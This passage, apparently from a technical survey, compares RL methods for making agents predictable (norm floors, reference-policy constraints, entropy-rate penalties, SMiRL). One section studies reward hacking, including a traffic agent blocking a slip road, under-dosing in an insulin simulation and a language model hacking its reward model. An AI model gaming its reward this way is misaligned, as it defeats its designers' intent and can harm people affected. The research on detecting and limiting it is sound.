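| 20% on each of five | 0.10 | no | no |
| a third on each of three | 0.17 | no | no |
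| 50% on each of two | 0.25 | yes | no |
| 80% on one, 5% on each of the others | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| 100% on one | 0.50 | yes | yes |

An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability meets a threshold of 0.2 but not 0.3. To reach 0.3, it must choose one action at least 72% of the time, or 77% if it divides the rest evenly among the other four.

### Twenty-five users and sixteen access points

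The users stand in a five-by-five grid. Between them are 16 access points that receive and process data packets. Each access point serves the four users around it, so a user in the middle can reach four points and a user in a corner can reach only one. At each step, a user either sends its oldest packet to one of the points or sends nothing. New packets arrive at random and expire after three steps.

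A user earns a reward of 1 when an access point processes its packet. If two users send to the same point at once, both transmissions fail. Suppose a user and its three neighbours all have packets, and each neighbour picks one of five actions uniformly at random. The user's packet avoids a collision $0.8^3 = 51\%$ of the time. If the neighbours always use other points, the packet never collides.

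Returns were higher with a floor of 0.3 than with 0.2. Ying and colleagues attribute this to users being able to learn which access points will be free when their neighbours act consistently. With the higher floor, the users settled on fixed actions, and each access point ended up serving only one user. Some users stopped sending altogether, either by choosing to send nothing or, at the edge of the grid, by choosing access points that didn't exist. Users who exchanged information with their direct neighbours did clearly better than users who exchanged none.

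The objective is the average reward over all users, so this outcome counts as a success. But if each of the 16 points serves one user, at least nine of the 25 users never deliver a packet. A floor of 0.3 rules out two users sharing a point by taking turns, because a user who sends on every other step scores only 0.25.

The result also depended on the dual step size $\eta$. With 25 users, each multiplier is $\eta/25$ times the user's shortfall. A user who chooses evenly among five actions is 0.2 short of a floor of 0.3, which gives a multiplier of 0.008 for $\eta=1$, 0.08 for $\eta=10$ and 0.8 for $\eta=100$. With $\eta=1$, the learned policy fell far short of the floor, and with $\eta=10$, training got stuck at a poor policy. The users who settled on fixed actions had trained with $\eta=100$.

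Ying and colleagues again ran only a few random seeds and reported the returns only as curves. Each run lasted only 12 steps, and the visit counts again leave out everything after a run ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, one of the three values they tried, the missing steps carry 28% of the weight. Taken literally, the formula then gives a score of at most 0.26, even for a user who never changes its action, so no policy could meet a floor of 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.8, a policy can meet that floor, but the user must spend 81% of the time on one action instead of 72%.

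The network is a favourable test because a user loses little by always doing the same thing. A user with an empty queue has nothing to send, so its choice of access point doesn't matter. In most tasks, the right action depends much more on the state.

### The same network with a high-entropy requirement

Ying and colleagues also ran the opposite test, requiring high entropy in the same network. This requirement conflicts with the reward because random choices cause collisions. They wanted to compare the constraint with what they call a gradient penalty, where the training loss includes the entropy of the next action multiplied by a fixed coefficient.

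No tested coefficient gave both a high return and a total violation below 1. With a coefficient of 0.025, the return was lower than the primal-dual method's, and the violation was still above 1. With 0.024, the return was higher, but the violation was far above 1. The primal-dual method achieved a good return within the limit at $\eta = 200$, after a simple grid search.

A 4% change in the coefficient has a surprisingly large effect, though with so few seeds some of the difference may be noise. The description of the test also refers back to the formula for the norm floor, so it is unclear exactly which entropy the constraint bounds. Still, the comparison illustrates the advantage of a constraint over a fixed weight. Both methods need tuning, but $\eta$ only affects how closely the agents approach a threshold the designer has already chosen.

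### Sensible responses count as randomness

As with the car at the traffic light, a norm floor in the network can penalise sensible responses along with randomness. Suppose user A has a packet on a random half of all steps and always sends it to an access point it shares with user B. User B always has a packet and can see A's queue. B's best policy is to send exactly when A has nothing to send. The pair then delivers one packet at every step, and A can always predict what B will do.

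However, B sends on half of all steps, so it scores 0.25. To meet a floor of 0.3, B must send on at most 28% of steps or at least 72%. At the lower rate the access point is often idle, and at the higher rate B's extra packets collide with A's. Either way, the pair delivers 0.78 packets per step instead of 1, and B becomes harder for A to predict.

The more an agent needs to adapt its actions to circumstances, the more a norm floor reduces its performance, even if its policy is already deterministic.

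### The floor does not choose the habit

A norm floor can also lock in a bad convention. Suppose two users always have packets and share two access points, with no other users nearby. They deliver two packets per step if they use different points, but none if they always use the same point. Both conventions have the maximum score of 0.5, so the floor doesn't favour the useful one.

The reward does favour the useful one, but the floor can override it. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the two users choose point 1. With exact gradients, training changes $a$ in the direction

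$$-2\,(2b-1)\ +\ \mu\,(2a-1),$$

where $\mu$ is the first user's multiplier. The first term comes from the reward and moves the user away from the point that the other prefers. The second comes from the floor and moves the user towards whichever point it already prefers. The same formula, with $a$ and $b$ exchanged, applies to the other user.

Suppose the two users start at $a = 0.60$ and $b = 0.65$. Without a floor, the small difference between them grows until each has its own access point, and they deliver two packets per step. With a floor of 0.3 and $\eta = 200$, the floor's term is larger than the reward's at the start, and both users choose point 1 more often. They settle at choosing it 67% of the time, slightly below the floor, and deliver 0.88 packets per step, compared with 1 if each chose by tossing a fair coin.

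If the agents had started on opposite sides of 50%, both terms would have pushed them apart, and the floor would have sped up the separation. A designer could therefore train without the floor first and add it once the agents have found a reasonable arrangement.

### A separate norm for each state

One possible remedy is to measure consistency within each state. Ying and colleagues did not test this, so what follows is analysis and not an experimental result. Define

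$$N(d_\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)^2.$$

This is the probability that an agent would choose the same action twice if it faced the same state twice. It equals 1 for every deterministic policy, including user B's policy of sending only when A's queue is empty and the car's policy of obeying the traffic lights. A floor on $N$ would therefore allow both policies. $N$ is also easy to estimate, because the inner sum comes directly from the policy's probabilities and doesn't require counting visits to states.

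The average can still hide randomness where it matters. A floor of 0.9 lets an agent toss a fair coin for 20% of its time, provided it is fully consistent for the other 80%. A car could use that allowance at every junction. The shadow reward shows a related problem. For action $a$ in state $s$ it is

$$2\pi(a\mid s) - \sum_b \pi(b\mid s)^2,$$

and its average over the agent's actions in a state is that state's own squared norm. Training thus rewards the agent for visiting states in which it already acts consistently. An agent could meet the floor by avoiding difficult situations, without learning to handle them predictably.

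Separate thresholds for each state would close both loopholes, although a neural network can meet them only approximately when there are too many states to check. Even with these thresholds, the constraint would not determine which habit the agent adopts. A user that looks only at its own queue has eight states and five actions, so it has $5^8 = 390{,}625$ deterministic policies, all with a perfect score. The constraint also remains nonconvex, for the same reason as the norm floor, and it helps only onlookers who can see the state.

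### Staying close to a named policy

Many of these difficulties arise because a norm floor requires the agent to have some habit but doesn't specify which. A designer who already has an acceptable policy can instead require the agent to stay close to it.

The geometry explains why this is easier. Since the squared norm equals $1/n$ plus the squared distance from the uniform distribution, a norm floor keeps the agent outside a ball around that distribution. With five actions and a squared norm of at least 0.6, the radius of this ball is 0.63. A limit on the distance from a reference policy keeps the agent inside a ball around a known point:

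$$\|d_\pi - d_{\text{ref}}\|_2 \le b.$$

The set of points inside a ball is convex, unlike the set outside it. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum d_\pi\log(d_\pi/d_{\text{ref}})$ also defines a convex set. So if the reference assigns the two users to different access points, a tight enough limit keeps them on different ones, and there is no second, worse solution where training could get stuck.

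Keeping an agent close to a reference policy requires someone to supply a good one. If the reference assigns both users to the same point, the constraint preserves the collisions. Staying close to the reference also doesn't guarantee consistent actions, because if the reference chooses actions at random, the agent has to as well.

### Two tests of reference constraints

Wolf and colleagues trained agents to explore while staying within a set distance of a reference policy. They used the penalty method described earlier to maximise the entropy of the agents' occupancy measures under this constraint.

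In the grid world, the reference policy goes right along the top edge and then down to the bottom-right corner. Wolf and colleagues limited the ℓ2 distance between the learned and reference policies' occupancy measures to 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0. A limit of 0 allows only the reference's own occupancy measure. As the limit rose, the learned policies moved further from this route and had higher entropy.

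The ℓ2 distance can be a misleading measure of similarity, though. Suppose one policy divides its time evenly among ten state-action pairs and another does the same among ten other pairs. The distance between them is $\sqrt{20\times 0.1^2} = 0.45$, so they would satisfy a limit of 0.5 despite having no pairs in common. The KL divergence between them is infinite. The route through the grid also spreads its visits over many squares, so the looser limits may have restricted the agent very little.

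The second test used KL divergence in PointMass, where the agent pushes a point around a flat surface. Wolf and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train a reference policy that moves the point to the centre. They then trained explorers with KL limits of 2, 20 and 200 and ran them from 30 starting positions. With higher limits, the explorers departed more from the reference policy's actions and covered the surface more evenly.

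These limits are very loose if the goal is predictability. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between how often the agent visits a place and how often the reference policy does. A value of 2 corresponds to a typical ratio of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and a value of 20 to about 485 million. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of visits the agent moves to other places is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. This bound is 10% for a KL divergence of 0.02, but it reaches 100% for a divergence of 2 and so rules nothing out. The experiment shows that one number can control how far an exploring agent strays from the reference, but not that someone who knew the reference policy could predict the agent.

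### Limiting reward hacking

A reference policy can also protect against a badly specified reward. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down (the proxy) but badly on what they wanted (the true reward). In one traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The agent controls some of the cars and learns to stop one of them on the slip road to a motorway. The motorway traffic then moves faster, which raises the average speed, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrive.

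The proxy seemed reasonable because speed correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their definition of reward hacking on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. A proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as one that imitates human driving. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

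They show that the damage depends on how far the new policy's occupancy measure $d_\pi$ moves from the base policy's measure $d_{\text{base}}$. They measure the change with the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d_\pi(s,a)-d_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{d_{\text{base}}(s,a)}.$$

This is a squared ℓ2 distance that gives more weight to pairs the base policy rarely visits. If the agent raises its time on some pair from 0.1% to 5%, the pair adds 2.4 to the χ² divergence. Raising its time on another pair from 50% to 54.9% changes the squared ℓ2 distance by the same amount but adds only 0.005 to the χ² divergence. Human drivers almost never stop on a slip road, so χ² penalises stopping there heavily. When the base policy visits all $N$ pairs equally often, the weights are equal and χ² is $N$ times the squared norm, minus 1. An upper limit on χ² is then an upper limit on the norm, the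 opposite of a norm floor.

Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the improvements over the base policy in average reward per step, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. After rescaling, the remainder has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift in visits can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any improvement in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

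Suppose $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 0.25$. The remainder can then account for at most $0.6\times0.5 = 0.3$ of the proxy's improvement. If the proxy improved by 0.4, the true reward improved by at least 0.125, but if the proxy improved by 0.2, the true reward may have fallen.

The bound doesn't guarantee that any policy improves on the base. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side is never positive. The bound also gives no useful information about behaviour that the base policy never shows, because χ² is then infinite. An agent limited in this way can't discover a completely new solution, even a good one. The bound also depends on $r$, which designers can't calculate exactly without knowing the true reward.

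### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, already uses the original model as a reference policy and penalises the KL divergence between the new model's choices and the original's in each state. This action-level penalty is easier to compute than an occupancy penalty, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in general it can't provide a comparable guarantee. For every common type of divergence and every way of scaling the penalty, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalised objective while its true reward falls.

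The construction relies on small changes that accumulate. Suppose an agent nearly always starts in a safe state, and at each step it has a 1% chance of moving to a harmful state that it can never leave. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it spends about half its discounted time in the harmful state. If training doubles the chance to 2%, that share rises to about two-thirds, even though the action-level KL divergence in the safe state is only 0.004.

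A simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes shows the same effect. The agent administers insulin under a proxy that gives too much weight to the drug's cost. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but over many steps it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A limit on the occupancy measure applies to the blood sugar levels as well as the actions.

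To apply such a limit without counting visits, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart. Its output estimates the logarithm of $d_\pi/d_{\text{base}}$. The agent then trains with PPO on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{base}}(s,a)},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the proxy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is a shadow reward. Because the network's estimates sometimes become extremely large, Laidlaw and colleagues clip them to keep training stable.

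### Results against action-level penalties

They compared the penalties in four environments: the traffic simulation, a pandemic simulation in which the agent sets lockdown rules, the insulin task, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the tomato grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

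| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action-level χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
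| State occupancy only, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| True reward (not available in practice) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty on state-action occupancy did better than action-level KL in all four environments. The difference was largest in the insulin task, where the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward and action-level KL achieved none. In the pandemic simulation, every penalised policy performed close to the base policy and far below what was possible. The occupancy measure also matters. In the traffic environment, the χ² penalty on states alone did worse than either action-level penalty and barely improved on the base policy.

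Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a real designer can't do. In the traffic environment, setting the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy to a quarter of its best strength gave a median of −54.4, almost as bad as no penalty. At half the best strength, the median improved to −1.35, but the results varied greatly between seeds. The bound suggests a strength of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, which gives a designer a range to search.

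For chatbots, the action-level and occupancy KL penalties are the same. A given text can arise from only one sequence of tokens, so summing the action-level divergences along that sequence gives the occupancy divergence exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared only KL and χ² for language models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a small reward model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The median true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the original model and 9.16 for training without a penalty.

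The more important difference was reliability. In a separate evaluation, another language model compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. With χ², the trained model won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five seeds. With KL, the median was similar, at 51.5%, but in one seed the model hacked the reward and won only 12%.

Action-level and occupancy penalties are equivalent when the text is the whole environment, but generally not when a model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns, because the replies it receives are partly random. Small changes in what the model writes can then lead to very different situations, as small changes in dose do for the patient.

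## Training for trajectories that are easy to forecast

A norm floor makes an agent repeat its actions, but people who share a corridor with a robot mostly want to know where it will be next. The entropy rate measures that uncertainty directly, as an average per step. Predictability-Aware RL, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, trains an agent to keep its entropy rate low while it earns reward. The agent maximises

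$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - k\,\bar h_\pi,$$

where $\bar h_\pi$ is the entropy rate under the policy $\pi$. The weight $k$ is the return that the agent will give up to lower its entropy rate by one nat per step. Like the weight on an entropy bonus, $k$ doesn't set a level of predictability directly.

### Turning the entropy rate into a reward

For a policy without memory, the entropy rate is the long-run average of the transition entropy $\ell(s)$. It can therefore be treated as an average reward, with $\ell(s)$ as the penalty for each visit to state $s$, and algorithms for maximising average reward already exist.

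The difficulty is that $\ell(s)$ depends on the policy. A visit to the depot costs the hospital robot 0.693 if it then goes left or right with equal probability, and nothing if it always goes left. The standard theory assumes that each action in each state has a fixed reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace $\ell(s)$ with a surrogate,

$$\sigma(s,a) = -\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\log P(s'\mid s,a),$$

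which is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. It depends on the environment alone.

Suppose the left corridor is now busy. A robot that enters it ends up in the near or far lane with equal probability, depending on who is in the way. The right corridor is empty. The surrogate entropy is then 0.693 for going left and 0 for going right.

| Share of trips to the left | True transition entropy at the depot | Average surrogate at the depot |
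|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.040 | 0.347 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The gap of 0.693 in the middle row is the entropy of the robot's own coin toss. In general, the gap is the mutual information between the action and the next state, which is zero for a deterministic policy and never negative, so the surrogate never exceeds the true entropy.

### Why a deterministic policy can be the minimiser

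The entropy rate is concave in the long-run occupancy measure. Its value at any point of the polytope of achievable measures is therefore at least a weighted average of its values at the corners, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. That corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which therefore has the lowest possible entropy rate. If the reward is also a long-run average, some deterministic policy also achieves the best trade-off between reward and entropy rate, because a linear function minus a concave one is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner.

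Minimising a concave function over a polytope can still be hard, because there may be an enormous number of corners to check. The surrogate avoids this problem because it is linear in the occupancy measure, so ordinary average-reward methods find a deterministic policy that minimises it. The surrogate equals the true entropy rate for every deterministic policy and never exceeds it for any other policy. The policy found therefore also minimises the true entropy rate, because its true rate equals its surrogate rate, which is no higher than any other policy's surrogate or true rate.

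The argument doesn't cover random policies that minimise the surrogate. If both corridors were empty, the surrogate would be zero even if the robot tossed a coin at the depot to choose between them. Jarne Ornia and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the penalty doesn't directly discourage exploration during training. But someone then has to remove the randomness before deployment, for example by having the robot always take its most likely action.

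Unlike a penalty, a limit on the entropy rate can make a random policy the best memoryless one. Suppose the hospital allows at most 0.3 nats per step. Always going left into the busy corridor exceeds the limit at 0.347 nats, while always going right produces zero. The best memoryless policy within the limit goes left at random on 18% of trips, which just meets the limit and earns more than always going right. A robot that followed a fixed timetable could go left on 86% of trips within the same limit, because its choice of corridor would be predictable and only its lane would be uncertain.

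### Detours around noisy places

In a noisy environment, a deterministic policy can still produce unpredictable trajectories. The robot that always goes left doesn't randomize its actions, but an observer can't predict which lane it will use. To become more predictable, it has to take the right corridor, which is slower. Going left earns 0.2 more reward per trip but adds 0.693 nats of entropy, so with reward measured as a long-run average, the robot switches to the right corridor once $k$ exceeds 0.29.

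Jarne Ornia and colleagues built two small grid tasks around such choices. In one, the agent must reach a goal without falling into lava, and much of the floor is slippery. On each slippery step, the agent has a 35% chance of turning in a random direction. A longer path around the edge is dry. Agents trained with PPO crossed the slippery part, while agents trained with the entropy penalty consistently took the dry path.

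In the other task, moving obstacles block the way and a switch turns them off. Using the switch reduces the reward for success from 1 to 0.95. The agents trained with the penalty learned to use the switch and then crossed freely. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show the returns and entropies for both tasks only as graphs.

The switch is harmless in a grid, but it shows that the agent can lower its entropy rate by making its surroundings more predictable, because the state includes the obstacles' positions. If the obstacles were people, the same penalty would reward the robot for keeping them out of its way.

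### Learning what is predictable

An agent in an unknown environment doesn't know the transition probabilities in the surrogate, so it has to learn them along with its policy.

1. The agent acts for a while and stores what happened.
2. A neural network learns from the stored data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. The logarithm of the network's squared error serves as the surrogate entropy of each step.
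4. One critic estimates future rewards, and another estimates how far future entropy will be above or below its long-run average.
5. The policy changes in the direction that raises the return minus $k$ times the entropy.

The network trains on data from a random policy before the agent starts learning, and the entropy penalty can start even later. If the learned probabilities are nearly right, the surrogate is too. For example, with 100 states and an error of 0.01 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the entropy estimate is off by at most about 0.1 nats. The convergence theorem covers only local optima and assumes an accurate model.

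Using the squared error assumes that the next state follows a bell curve, an assumption that fits the busy corridor badly. The network's best single guess would be a point between the two lanes, and its error would grow with the distance between them, while the entropy would stay at 0.693. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and note that the method would also work with other kinds of model.

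### Results in traffic and on simulated bodies

The entropy rates in the experiments are averages of the logarithm of the squared prediction error. They can be negative, and a drop of 1 means that the typical squared error fell by a factor of 2.7. They are not quite in nats, because the formula leaves out a factor of one half. The network also takes the action as an input, so the figures don't directly measure the randomness in the agent's choice of action.

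In the motorway simulation, a car earns reward for driving at a target speed among other cars and loses it for collisions. DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action, was a second baseline alongside PPO.

| Agent | Return | Steps per run | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 17.5 | 20.9 | 6.51 | −0.37 |
| PPO | 18.9 | 24.4 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| PPO with penalty, $k=0.1$ | 21.1 | 28.6 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
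| PPO with penalty, $k=0.5$ | 21.0 | 29.6 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| PPO with penalty, $k=1$ | 20.9 | 29.6 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

The cars trained with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. They received about 9% less reward per step than PPO at $k=1$, but their total return was higher because their runs lasted longer. Nearly all of the gain in predictability came with the smallest weight.

At a roundabout, the penalty had the opposite effect on speed. Most of the uncertainty comes from the roundabout, so the car learned to get through it quickly, at a steady speed of 3.75. Its entropy rate was −2.13 and its return was 18.0. Agents with higher entropy rates, between −0.55 and −0.23, drove at 2.7 to 3.1 and earned returns between 22.5 and 29.3. The fast car also had the shortest runs, at 23 steps compared with 27 to 33. A crash ends a run early, so it probably crashed more often. Its constant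 speed made it easy to forecast, but other drivers would presumably prefer a car that gives way.

In the remaining tasks, simulated bodies learn to move forward in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives the return, with the entropy rate in brackets, for policies that always execute their average action. Each figure is a mean over ten trained agents.

| Task | PPO | $k=0.05$ | $k=0.1$ | $k=0.25$ | $k=0.5$ |
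|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs) | 3,145 (0.74) | 3,414 (−0.16) | 2,278 (−0.20) | 1,794 (−1.51) | 1,212 (−1.98) |
| Ant (four legs) | 3,014 (0.52) | 3,185 (0.27) | 2,634 (−0.41) | 1,612 (−4.77) | 1,218 (−6.44) |
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 (0.82) | 5,116 (0.27) | 5,342 (0.11) | 5,687 (−0.37) | 4,463 (−0.97) |

At the smallest penalty weight, the entropy rate fell in all three tasks with little change in return. At $k=0.5$, return fell by about 60% in Walker and Ant but by only 14% in HalfCheetah. At $k=0.25$, HalfCheetah's return was higher than without a penalty. However, the spread in return between runs was over 1,000 in every task, so small differences mean little.

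The PPO agents earned more reward and had lower entropy rates when they used the average action instead of sampling. Ant's reward rose from 2,459 to 3,014, and its entropy rate fell from 0.80 to 0.52. The other two bodies showed the same pattern.

The penalty in these tasks rewards movements that the agent's own network can easily predict, such as those that keep the body in a small range of positions. It can't steer the agent away from noise, because MuJoCo's physics has no randomness once the state and action are known. The experiments didn't test whether a person watching would also find the rewarded movements easier to predict.

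### Limiting how much the agent looks

*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) trains a policy with a limit on the number of bits of information it may take from its observations. The agent responds by choosing situations that need little attention, much as a driver might keep a long gap to avoid having to watch every movement of the car in front.

An encoder turns each observation $s_t$ into a short internal code $z_t$, and the policy sees only the code. A learned model $m$ predicts the next code from the current code and action. The cost of an observation is

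$$\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder's distribution. If the model already predicted the code, the observation costs nothing on average. The agent pays only for news. Training keeps the discounted sum of these costs below a limit $C$ with a Lagrange multiplier, so the designer sets a number of bits and the algorithm finds the price.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones that compress each observation separately. With a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, the method reached a return of 3,562 with the Walker body. A version with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, reached 1,978, and the methods without prediction reached about 530.

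In one driving simulation, the car could overtake by using the lane for oncoming traffic, and it overtook fewer cars when the policy was allowed fewer bits. In another, the car had to stay in its lane, and the reward encouraged aggressive driving. The policy used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and under a tight limit on bits it kept a gap of more than 30 metres.

Policies that used few bits also coped better with missing observations, since they could continue from their own predictions. The theorem shows that if such a policy ignores every observation, its return falls by at most $\sqrt{C/2}$ times the highest possible return of any run, which is 10% for $C=0.02$. But at 0.3 bits per observation with $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is about 21 nats and the bound exceeds the highest possible return, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

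A limit on bits penalises sensible responses, as a norm floor does. A car that faces a red light half the time, at random, needs one bit per light to obey them all. With 0.3 bits per light, it can respond correctly at most 81% of the time. It could also choose a road without lights, or rely on the lights' timing if they follow a schedule. The method is meant to encourage these solutions. Eysenbach and colleagues accept that policies that use few bits will often earn less reward on their training task. They add that the limit may hinder exploration, because the most informative states can be the hardest to compress.

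The method also measures surprise in the agent's own representation of the scene, whose contents are determined by its encoder. If the encoder leaves out pedestrians, their movements add nothing to the penalty, however unpredictable the scene is to other observers.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared this method with their own version based on soft actor-critic and with DDPG, whose policies are always deterministic. The table again gives the return, with the entropy rate in brackets.

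| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper (one leg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 1,371 (4.14) | 10,830 (3.84) | 1,080 (0.89) |
| Entropy-rate penalty, $k=0.5$ | 5,236 (−0.27) | 11,015 (0.07) | 2,645 (−3.69) |
| Entropy-rate penalty, $k=1$ | 6,173 (−0.70) | 11,134 (−0.02) | 1,557 (−4.28) |
| Robust predictable control, 2 bits | 2,085 (1.81) | 5,105 (2.94) | 2,667 (0.98) |
| Robust predictable control, 5 bits | 5,640 (1.92) | 6,003 (2.55) | 2,457 (1.19) |

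DDPG had the highest entropy rate on Ant and HalfCheetah even though its policies contain no randomness, so a deterministic policy can still be hard for a learned model to forecast. The entropy-rate penalty gave the lowest entropy rates everywhere, as expected, since no other method trains for them. To make the models comparable, Jarne Ornia and colleagues removed the encoder's ability to compress, which defeats much of the rival method's purpose, and they call the comparison qualitative. The table doesn't include a soft actor-critic agent without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty lowered reward.

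### Rewarding familiar states

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler signal. Its method, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, rewards an agent for being in states that resemble those it has already visited in the same run. After each step, the algorithm fits a distribution $p$ to all the states so far, and the reward for the next state $s$ is $\log p(s)$. In Tetris, for example, $p$ records how often each square of the board has held a block. If a square has been empty 90% of the time, leaving it empty adds −0.11 to the reward and filling it adds −2.30.

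The agent also observes the fitted distribution and the time, so it can plan for how its present behaviour will change later rewards. It can accept surprise now to reduce it later, like someone who goes out into the rain to build a shelter.

This reward alone was enough to learn some games. On a small Tetris board, SMiRL played almost perfectly and stopped losing, because clearing full rows keeps the board nearly empty. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents that sought novelty did badly in the same tasks, including a humanoid that jumped off the cliff.

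SMiRL failed in some environments until Berseth and colleagues changed how they trained it. In Doom, the agent at first learned to die as soon as possible because each new life began in a familiar place, so they made it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it piled the pieces into one tower to end the game quickly, until they let the run continue after each loss. On a treadmill, it needed an added bonus for novelty to learn a good walking gait. In a maze with a safe room, it needed a bonus for visiting new places to explore enough to find the room.

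### The agent that does nothing

An obvious way to avoid surprise is to stay in a dark, empty room. Critics of the free energy principle, a theory of the brain that inspired SMiRL, call this the dark-room problem.

Berseth and colleagues reply that doing nothing often leads to surprising states. They distinguish static environments, where little happens unless the agent acts, from unstable ones, where other agents or natural forces keep changing things. A Tetris player who does nothing soon has a full board, and a humanoid on a pedestal gets knocked off. To measure the difference, they compared state entropy under SMiRL, a random policy and a novelty-seeking agent. In Tetris, SMiRL's entropy was 11.9 below the random policy's and the novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 above it, so keeping the state predictable takes skill. In Berzerk, an Atari game, SMiRL's was only 2.9 below and the novelty-seeking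 agent's was 17.2 above, so it takes very little skill there.

Under this reply, the objection still holds for static environments. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do badly on most Atari games, and a quiet warehouse at night is more like Berzerk than Tetris. The early deaths in Doom also show that even in an unstable environment, an agent doesn't have to cope with the instability if it can escape.

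A task reward gives the agent a reason to act, but how well this works depends on the weight $k$. If both of the hospital robot's corridors were busy, each trip would add 0.693 nats. A robot that received a reward of 1 per trip and could wait at the depot without penalty would stop delivering once $k$ exceeded 1.44. Something similar seems to have happened with the Ant body. The task gives a reward of about 1 per step for not falling over, and the rest of the return comes from moving forward. At $k=0.5$, the agent stayed up longer than the PPO agent but received only 1.2 per step, compared with 3.7 for PPO, so it was barely moving forward.

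Giving a modest weight to avoiding surprise can improve performance on the task. When Berseth and colleagues added SMiRL's reward to the task reward, a humanoid learned to walk faster and fell less often. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports a similar result in a simulation of energy pricing, where a weight of about 0.12 made energy use steadier than with PPO alone. In both cases, the surprising events (falls and erratic demand) were mostly ones the designers already wanted to avoid.

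### Keeping the state distribution narrow at every step

Predictability can also mean that someone who knows the policy and the time, but hasn't seen the agent, can tell roughly where it is. Akshay and colleagues study this version by limiting the entropy of the state distribution at every time step after an optional warm-up period.

In the four-state example, the limit on entropy is 1.092, and only a random choice stays within it. The agent starts in states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.4. Its only choice is in state 1, where action a leads to state 2 and action b leads to state 3. It then moves at random among the other three states and never returns to state 1. The transition probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 from state 2 to states 3 and 4, 1/2 each from state 3 to states 2 and 4, and 1/3 and 2/3 from state 4 to states 2 and 3.

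| Probability of action a | Entropy after 1 step | Entropy after 4 steps | Highest at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.098 | 1.088 | 1.098 |
| 0 | 0.963 | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| 0.7 | 1.085 | 1.091 | 1.091 |

Always choosing a breaks the limit after one step, and always choosing b breaks it after four.

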